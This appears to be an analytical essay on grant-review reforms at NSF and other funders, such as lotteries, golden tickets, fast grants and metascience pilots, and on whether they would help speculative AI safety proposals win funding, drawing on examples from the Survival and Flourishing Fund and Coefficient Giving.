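On August 17, NSF issued 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion. NSF said many of them will allow structured experiments to test whether changes in proposal design, award length, review method and speed lead to better and more ambitious research. The agency also mentioned pilots to find unconventional proposals that might not get through a consensus panel. These sound like golden tickets, though NSF didn't use the term.

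In September, the National Science Foundation promised to experiment with golden tickets and with distributed review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. The promise appeared in a longer statement that Brian Stone released with his short public message. Stone still called ordinary merit review the gold standard.

It is unclear how far the golden ticket trial has gone. In July Kratsios wrote that NSF's technology directorate had begun piloting the tickets, but in September Stone wrote that NSF "will experiment" with them. Kratsios may have meant the design of the pilot and Stone its launch. Neither named a program, gave the number of tickets or explained whether a ticket guarantees anything.

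On October 8, NSF announced that it was setting up its Office of Metascience as a testbed for new review and funding mechanisms. The same day, it issued a statement with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) that could matter more for lotteries. According to NSF, the two agencies plan to cooperate on improving research review and to explore coordinated experiments with other countries' metascience units. One of UKRI's research councils already uses a draw in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme, so a joint experiment could let NSF study lotteries before holding one itself.

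In October, NASA announced a metascience initiative and wider use of dual-anonymous review, in which reviewers and applicants don't know each other's identities. The announcement didn't mention lotteries or golden tickets, but anonymous review would make it harder for reviewers to use a golden ticket on a friend's proposal.

### What officials can defend in public

#### The loser who wants a reason

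The accountability objection to a lottery is that nobody can give losing applicants a reason that they could dispute or use to write a better proposal, as they could with a panel's reviews. Taxpayers have a similar complaint, since no official can explain why one project deserved public money more than another that was equally eligible.

Kratsios similarly criticizes the panel as a "convenient liability shield" because officials can attribute its decisions to the scientific community, and no individual has to answer for them. By this standard a lottery is worse, since officials could blame chance. A golden ticket makes one person responsible for each risky decision. But NSF removes reviewers' names before it sends out reviews, so the public wouldn't know who that person was unless the agency changed this practice.

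The usual reply is that luck has always helped decide among proposals above a quality threshold. *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), an opinion article in The Transmitter, defends a lottery among those proposals on this ground. When a panel explains a difference of a tenth of a point, another panel would often have contradicted its reason. As in New Zealand, applicants who lost the draw would know that their proposals were good enough, and the agency could still give a full explanation to everyone rejected in the first screening.

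Congress is more likely to ask why an agency funded a project than why it rejected one. The 2017 law already requires NSF's public notice of each award to explain how the project meets the merit criteria. An official can explain this for a lottery winner only if reviewers judged the project worth funding. If the threshold for entering the lottery were too low, the agency would have to defend projects that its own reviewers doubted.

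#### Whether a draw resists political pressure

Another reply is that a draw is harder to steer politically than a list that officials compile. Suppose reviewers find 40 proposals fundable, there is money for ten, and a political appointee dislikes eight of the 40. If the appointee picks the winners, none of the eight will get a grant. In a fair draw, two of the eight would win on average, and the chance that none would is about 8 percent. The chance that none would win in two such fair draws is less than 1 percent.

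This protection covers only the draw itself. If the appointee removes the eight proposals beforehand, the other 32 compete fairly for the ten grants and the result shows no sign of interference. Reviewing the pool before the draw would reconcile a lottery with the 2025 order, but it would also give appointees this opportunity. An agency could make interference visible by publishing how many proposals reviewers passed and how many entered the draw. It could also let appointees object only after the draw, so that each veto would leave a gap in the list of winners.

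A lottery does not help applicants whom an agency rules ineligible before the draw. Eos' *Graduate Students' NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being “Returned Without Review”* reports that NSF turned away at least dozens of graduate fellowship applicants as ineligible, although their research appeared to fall within the fields NSF had listed. One was a student studying photosynthesis in bromeliads. Applicants who appealed learned that the decision was final, and some suspected that NSF was screening for words the administration disliked, though nobody has shown this. Their complaint suggests that people care a lot about being able to check the reason for a decision, and a recorded draw is easier to check than an unexplained ruling on eligibility.

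#### Wider discretion for staff

Lotteries and golden tickets both limit what agency staff decide, but much of current policy gives staff more control. Kratsios and Vought want program officers to have "genuine discretion" to shape a field, and NSF's December 2025 rules already let them make decisions with fewer outside reviews. Supporters of staff discretion can point to ARPA-E, where program directors who backed disputed proposals did not significantly hurt short-term results.

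Critics have good reasons to worry about copying that model now. Under the 2025 order, program officers' recommendations go to appointees who must not routinely defer to them, so giving officers more discretion may give the appointees more too. With fewer outside reviews, applicants and congressional committees also have less evidence for checking a decision. A good program officer can see value in a proposal that a panel misses, but a timid one can use the same freedom to drop a proposal that might cause trouble.

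A golden ticket could avoid some of this by giving discretion to outside scientists. But Kratsios and Vought describe ticket holders as "agency technical reviewers," which could include agency staff. NSF now allows a program officer to supply one of a proposal's reviews. If that officer also held a ticket, they could both champion the proposal and recommend the award. NSF could prevent this by giving tickets only to outside reviewers.

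Some researchers distrust the new Office of Metascience for similar reasons. Times Higher Education's *Scholars ‘not yet convinced by metascience movement’* reports fears that Trump could use the office to interfere in funding decisions, and quotes a public administration scholar who thinks an evaluation office has to be independent and trusted. NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* lists it within the director's office. There it can run experiments across the agency, but it is also close to the leaders whose policies it will evaluate.

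Berna Devezer, a professor at the University of Idaho, objects to a central unit no matter who runs it. In a passage quoted in *Meta Morsels 4* (Curry, 2026), she warns that an office built to find single answers and apply them across an agency could reshape science around whatever is easy to measure. This is a real danger for speculative work, because citation counts over a few years would probably favor the method that picks the safest projects. That is a reason to run small experiments and expand the methods that do best slowly, but without experiments NSF would still have to choose a method and would know less about it.

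Jason Gallo, the office's director, told a meeting in Barcelona in November that he hopes to earn trust by having its experiments independently evaluated and publishing all findings, including negative ones. Outsiders will be able to check this most easily if NSF announces each trial in advance, with the number of tickets or draws and the outcomes it will measure. The office plans to start building research teams across different institutions in early 2027.

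## Whether these mechanisms would help speculative AI safety proposals

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of it deals with failures that already occur, such as a self-driving car misreading an unusual road. The more speculative part deals with the possibility that future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Many qualified reviewers doubt that this could happen, so they doubt the premise of proposals based on it.

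The case for a public agency funding speculative AI safety proposals through a lottery, golden ticket, fast grant or FRO rests on four claims: panels reject good proposals of this kind, the mechanism removes the cause of those rejections, the mechanism chooses well, and a public agency is a sensible place to use it. If any of these is false, the case is much weaker.

### Whether panels reject good proposals

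The fullest public record of how NSF handles AI safety comes from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it ran with two linked philanthropies, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF toward that total. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, up to five of at most $800,000 over three years and up to four of at most $1.5 million over four years.

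The call defined safety broadly enough to include some speculative work. It covered systems that competently pursue an objective nobody intended, and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. But every applicant had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan to test the method on an actual system, even if only a small one. NSF returned applications for the larger awards without review if they lacked such a test. Someone developing a theory of systems that don't exist yet would have had trouble meeting these criteria, even with open-minded reviewers.

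NSF later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, about one year's funding. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For example, a University of Virginia team is stress-testing the software of autonomous vehicles with rare but realistic scenarios. Two projects deal with generative AI, and one of them, at Harvard, aims for mathematical assurance that such systems will not stray from their intended behavior in the near and the long term. NSF's summaries do not mention catastrophic risk.

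This pattern could have arisen because cautious reviewers rejected bolder proposals, the criteria discouraged them, or few people wrote any. We can't tell which from the list of winners. According to Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research*, Michael Littman, who ran the NSF division responsible, said the agency had received "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals," but we can't tell from this remark how many were speculative or what became of them.

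The philanthropies were in a better position to know whether the panels had turned down a lot of excellent work. NSF made all the award decisions, but it let its partners observe the review and see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews without the reviewers' names. Open Philanthropy could have noticed such rejections, and might have funded some of the work directly if the confidentiality rules allowed. The program ended after two deadlines and NSF now lists it as archived, but the call had planned that end from the start, so it doesn't suggest that the partners were disappointed.

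The evidence for the first claim is therefore thin. General studies suggest that grant review disfavors novel work, and there is no obvious reason AI safety would be an exception. A count of good speculative safety proposals that a panel rejected would be much more convincing, but making one would require access to the rejected proposals.

### Which barrier each mechanism removes

Even if panels reject such proposals, the right remedy depends on why. The table lists the likely barriers and the mechanisms that address them, including two barriers that none of the mechanisms removes.

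| Barrier | Mechanism that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Noise near the funding line | Tie-break lottery | The proposal must first score close to the line |
| Most reviewers doubt catastrophic risk | Golden ticket | One reviewer must take the risk seriously |
| Slow decisions | Fast grant | The money may run out before a long project ends |
| Awards too small for the work | FRO | The team needs a defined product and tens of millions of dollars |
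| The call's criteria exclude the idea | None | Someone must write a different call |
| The applicant has no eligible institution | None | A host organization or another funder must step in |

Noise in review affects AI safety proposals no more than others, so a tie-break lottery would help them only as much as it helps any other proposal. A threshold lottery could help them more, but reviewers who doubt a proposal's premise would still decide whether it enters the pool.

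Doubt about catastrophic risk is the barrier most specific to this field. Because the doubt is shared, adding reviewers doesn't average it away. Rating scales make the problem worse by limiting how strongly one reviewer can favor a project. Suppose everyone agrees that an ordinary project is worth 1 unit, and that a speculative one would be worth 100 if the danger is real and the method works. Four reviewers think the chance of that is 0.5 percent and a fifth thinks it is 20 percent, so the four value the project at 0.5 units and the fifth at 20, for an average of 4.4. On a five-point scale, though, the four might give it a 3 and the fifth can give it at most a 5. Its mean score would then be 3.4, below that of an ordinary project that everybody scores 4.

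A golden ticket lets the fifth reviewer express a view that the scoring scale cuts off. But that reviewer may be wrong. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, the ticket replaces a project worth 1 with one worth 0.5. Averaging the estimates directly wouldn't avoid this, because the reviewer with the most extreme belief would have the most control, and applicants can always claim higher stakes.

Whether a golden ticket helps also depends on who reads the proposal. If, as an invented example, one reviewer in ten takes catastrophic risk seriously, a proposal with three randomly chosen reviewers has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one who does and a 3 percent chance of getting at least two. With two reviewers, now NSF's minimum, the chance of getting at least one is 19 percent. A ticket could therefore raise such a proposal's prospects a good deal, but even with three reviewers, about three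 times in four nobody on the panel would be inclined to use it. A program officer who picks reviewers carefully could do much better than chance.

Award size matters for some kinds of safety work and not others. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a private funder that channels money from the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, recommended between $202,000 and $258,000 each for research led by John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. All three amounts would have fitted under NSF's caps. But the fund's largest recommendation that year was about $2 million, a tenth of the minimum Convergent Research looks for in an FRO. A team that needs 20 engineers for five years, for instance to build secure hardware for governing AI, would need a different kind of funder.

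### Whether the mechanisms would choose well

#### A draw ignores importance

A lottery treats every proposal in the pool as equally valuable, which is a serious drawback if a few projects matter far more than the rest. Suppose there is money for 10 of 50 fundable safety proposals, and five are worth 20 units each and the others 1. A lottery funds one of the five on average, for an expected total value of 29. The expected total is 57.5 for a panel that gives each of the five a 50 percent chance of selection, and 19.5 for a panel that gives each a 10 percent chance.

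A lottery does better than a panel only if reviewers are less likely than chance to pick the most important proposals. This is a much stronger claim than saying reviewers' judgments are noisy, since a noisy panel still does at least as well as a lottery on average. Advocates have to show that reviewers rank the most important proposals lower because they doubt the premise, and that these proposals still pass the first screening.

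#### A champion may share the applicant's assumptions

Wang's comparison using conference papers found no sign that a lone supporter knows something that isn't reflected in the average score. A further worry in AI safety is that a reviewer who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely has a reason to back any proposal that aims to prevent one, including a bad one. The reviewer's decision to use a golden ticket might then depend mostly on their opinion of the risk and little on the method.

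The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to a working example. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 speculators, each with a budget, typically $400,000, from which they can recommend grants without anyone else's agreement. Their combined budget was about $20 million in February 2025, up from an initial $4 million. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) says Tallinn gave him $200,000 to distribute "in any way I see fit." SFF's earlier *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that the grants may not match the fund's long-term vision, because individuals choose them rather than a committee.

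Unlike a reviewer with a golden ticket, a speculator who chooses badly loses influence. In the fund's own example, a speculator with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. In the next full grant round, other evaluators estimate that the grant was worth $33,000, measured against the best dollar spent in that round. The fund leaves out the speculator's own scores if the speculator is also an evaluator. Tallinn chooses the multiplier used to refill budgets. In the example it is three, so the speculator gains $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. With that multiplier, a speculator's budget holds steady if the evaluators value the grant at about $16,700, a third of its cost.

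This discourages favors to friends, but it rewards agreement with the next round's evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that speculators who want a larger budget should make grants that the next round will value highly, though they may spend on other things. Speculators who follow this incentive try to predict evaluators' opinions, which is odd for people whose purpose is to see what others miss. The next round's evaluation also comes within months, while the research may take years to produce results.

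Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts speculation grants to the recommended organizations at about $7.7 million, of which $0.59 million, or 8 percent, was more than the evaluators would have given. This suggests that the evaluators approved of most of the speculation funding these organizations received. But seven organizations on the fund's list account for the whole $0.59 million, so the figure omits any organization that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation. It therefore can't show how often speculators backed something the evaluators thought worthless.

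The main grant process also gives weight to individual enthusiasm. Each evaluator, or recommender, estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and adjusts these estimates after discussion with the others. Tallinn then decides how much to defer to each recommender, and software uses both to calculate the grants. One simulated recommender uses the average of everyone's estimates, roughly like a panel mean.

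In 2025 this simulated average directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended, and it gave nothing to 57 of the 88 entries on the fund's list. The fund recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Three recommenders in one track of the round directed 97 percent of that money, and none of it came from the average. The fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, and nearly three quarters of that came from the average. A zero doesn't mean that the average recommender thought a group unworthy, because the average's share of the money ran out before it got far down its list. But the contrast shows how much the choice between averaging and championing can matter, even among people who nearly all take AI risk seriously.

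It also shows how small the field is. Two of the recommenders in another track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, although that track supplied only $46,000 of its money. Soares is also a speculator, as are several other people who run or work at organizations that apply for this kind of funding. A public agency that gave golden tickets to the people who best understand speculative safety research would have the same problem, and NSF's conflict-of-interest rules would probably exclude many of them.

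A partial answer is for funders to ask every reviewer to assume that the danger is real and then judge whether the proposed work would reduce it. Skeptics could answer that question honestly, and a champion would have to do more than argue that the problem is important. Impetus Grants already asks its reviewers how much an idea would matter if true.

#### Weak work labeled as safety

If a label improves an applicant's chances, more applicants will use it. NSF evidently expected this, because it excluded proposals that would apply existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety, or that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. A strict definition also has drawbacks. NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which many people in the field consider a real safety concern.

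A lottery makes it more worthwhile to relabel other research as safety work, because a proposal only has to pass the first screening. Suppose 40 genuine safety proposals and 60 relabeled ones compete for ten awards, and the screening passes 90 percent of the genuine ones and 30 percent of the others. The pool then holds 36 genuine proposals and 18 relabeled ones, so genuine work wins 6.7 awards on average. If the lottery doubles the number of relabeled proposals, the pool is evenly split and genuine work wins only five on average.

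Golden tickets are less exposed to relabeled proposals, since a reviewer has to be excited enough to champion each one, and most champions of AI safety would notice that a proposal isn't about AI safety. FROs are the least exposed because a funder examines each one at length and can check the result against a stated goal. Fast grants fall in between. The Fast Grants program limited relabeling by requiring applicants to be working on Covid-19 already, and a safety program could ask for the same kind of evidence. But that would exclude newcomers from other fields, who might have the most unusual ideas.

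### Whether public agencies are the place to try

Speculative AI safety research already has funders that don't use consensus panels, and some of them spend much more than NSF did.

| Funder or program | Who chooses | Money | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Program officers and division directors, advised by reviewers | $10 million a year planned for 2023 and 2024 | Six months, as a target |
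| SFF, main process | 12 recommenders in 2025, with Tallinn | $34.3 million recommended in 2025 | Six to eight months |
| SFF, speculation grants | About 40 individuals, each acting alone | About $20 million in combined budgets | As little as a week |
| Coefficient Giving | Program staff | $168 million committed in 2024 | No fixed time |

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the $168 million covers technical AI safety, security and efforts to build up the field, and that the organization now gives substantially more and decides faster. Its staff don't just wait for proposals. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, says that trainees work with a program officer there to investigate possible grants, interview outside experts, process unsolicited proposals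 and pitch neglected projects to people who might carry them out. Staff take advice from the outside experts but don't average their scores.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said it planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, counted 89 organizations in the 2025 round and put AI's share of the money at 86 percent. Most of these grants provide general support to organizations. They pay for policy groups, journalism and training as well as research, so the totals overstate what a scientist with a project proposal could compete for.

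A speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the fund's main round, and over 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. One speculator's approval is therefore enough to get a divisive proposal past the stage where it would fail in a threshold lottery. Of the 88 entries on the 2025 list, 82 had received a speculation grant, and about half of those grants were for $40,000 or less. For the groups that received these smaller grants, the early money served more to get them into the main round than to fund their projects.

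Other private programs give individuals similar power. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started making grants in 2017 when few others funded AI safety, is now closing. *Closing the LTFF* notes that other funders have since set up high-volume programs, and that there is strong interest in how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The fund's successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, says it will make fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure, with a full-time team choosing the grants (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). On Manifund, a site where individuals regrant donors' money, most of the listed grants from 2025 and 2026 are between $5,000 and $100,000.

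Britain has also put public money into dedicated AI safety programs. The government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million and awards of up to £1 million. ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who is also one of SFF's speculators, shaped that program as its director. Applicants to these programs don't have to persuade a general computer science panel that the subject matters.

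All this weakens the case for a trial at NSF. A $10 million program would add about 6 percent to what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2024. The founders of the Transformative AI Fund expect a lot more philanthropic money to arrive and think the field lacks organizations to use it. If they are right, a shortage of people to carry out good speculative ideas is holding those ideas back, and a new way of choosing among proposals won't fix that.

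There are still reasons to want a public funder. Private money for AI safety depends on a few donors who know one another's views. Tallinn is the only donor behind SFF's speculation grants, so research that he and the people he trusts consider hopeless has few other sources of funding. If much of the new money comes from AI companies' employees, some researchers will also want a funder with no stake in those companies. Private programs can also be hard to enter without connections. *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, a page from FAR.AI about grants it makes from $12 million of Open Philanthropy's money, says that for lack of time FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record.

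An unknown researcher at a small university would do better in an open competition with a draw than in a system that relies on nominations. This is a more persuasive argument for lotteries than the one about cautious panels. It supports them as a way to reach people outside the existing network, whether or not they help speculative ideas.

None of these funders appears to have published a comparison of the projects it supported with those it turned down. Their records show that individuals can award large sums without a consensus panel, but not that they chose better than a panel would have.

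### Award times and the pace of AI

Coefficient Giving says it is changing how it works because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive soon. Waiting does more harm in this field than in most if results about today's systems lose their value when new systems replace them.

NSF published its safety call on February 27, 2023, with a first deadline on May 26. If NSF met its six-month target, first-round applicants heard back in late November, nine months after the call. Second-round applicants, who applied in January 2024, would have heard in mid-July and could have been working until 2027 or 2028 on questions that fitted a call written in early 2023. One award listed on Grant Engine, supported by an NSF–Open Philanthropy partnership, uses small self-driving cars as a testbed and runs until July 2027.

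A researcher can still send a safety proposal to NSF's general call for computing research, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*, which accepts proposals at any time but ties panel review to target dates in February and September. Someone who finished a proposal the day after the February 2026 date would have waited seven months for the next one and perhaps six more for a decision. If the results lose half their value every year, they would lose a little more than half of it over those 13 months, compared with about 6 percent if the decision took one month.

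Nobody has measured how quickly safety results go out of date. A test of one model's behavior may be obsolete in a year, while a proof or a general method for inspecting models could last much longer. The need for speed therefore favors fast grants for tests of specific models, even if quick review leads to more mistakes, but it is little help in deciding how to fund proofs and general methods.

Speed also matters less when the research is slow. Cutting selection from nine months to one shortens the total time for a three-year project by 18 percent, from 45 months to 37, and for a six-month project from 15 months to seven. Speculative theory tends to take years, so a fast grant is mostly useful as a first installment for the proposals that have the most trouble convincing a panel.

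SFF uses its speculation grants this way. A speculator can approve one within a week, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval, while the main round takes six to eight months. The fund subtracts the early grant from whatever it recommends later, so an applicant who gets $50,000 in the spring and a $200,000 recommendation in the fall receives $150,000 more. Applicants for speculation grants have to submit the same full application as in the main round, which helps the evaluators but doesn't save the applicants any work.

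Private funders are also trying to shorten the main round. Lightcone Commons, a new program with initial money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving's main donor) and others, plans to use SFF's process with lighter applications and four rounds a year, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. NSF could also run its panels more often, without lotteries or golden tickets, if it had the staff.

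### A dedicated program with chosen reviewers

A public agency could instead issue a call for speculative AI safety research and choose reviewers who take the problem seriously. Applicants would not have to persuade reviewers that the problem is worth studying, and safety proposals would compete only with one another. The agency could still use ordinary panels and average their scores.

In the earlier example, a speculative proposal with three random reviewers had a 3 percent chance of getting at least two who took the risk seriously. If half of the reviewers in a dedicated program do, the chance rises to 50 percent. A golden ticket on an ordinary panel raises the chance of funding to at most 27 percent. With golden tickets in the dedicated program, the proposal would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one reviewer who takes the risk seriously. On these numbers, choosing the reviewers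 helps more than changing the decision rule.

A dedicated program is also easier to defend under the legal rules for grants, because a call for work on catastrophic risk makes that work part of the program's goals. Officials can cite the call when they have to explain an award. It doesn't require a reviewer to override colleagues, as a golden ticket does, or reject applicants by chance, as a lottery does.

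If the agency picks only reviewers who believe in the danger, it faces a version of the champion problem that is worse in some respects, because the whole panel may share the applicants' blind spots and nobody will ask whether the research agenda makes sense. A better panel would mix people who know speculative safety work with experts in neighboring fields, such as software verification or security, who agree to judge the methods assuming the premise is true. Because the field is small, conflicts of interest would be common, and the agency would have to recruit some reviewers from abroad, as the Villum Foundation does.

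Safe Learning-Enabled Systems shows that setting up a dedicated program isn't enough. It had its own call and money, and philanthropic partners who care about catastrophic risk, but most of the projects in its announcement were about robots, vehicles and other existing systems. Its criteria asked for rigorous evidence of safety in a specified setting, which is sensible for engineering but hard to provide when nobody yet knows how to pose the question precisely. A call for speculative work would need different criteria. Funders could ask applicants what the project would teach if the main idea failed, as the Austrian program does, and drop the requirement for a test on an actual system.

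A dedicated program also lasts only as long as someone funds it. NSF's ended after two rounds, and the agency has cut many of its programs since. A possible successor would be narrower. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, reported in 2026 that NSF and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency were planning a university program called AI Forge, to be run by a nonprofit, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. One-year projects would suit work on current models, but hardly anyone could develop a new theory of AI safety in that time. Independent researchers and nonprofits also couldn't apply.
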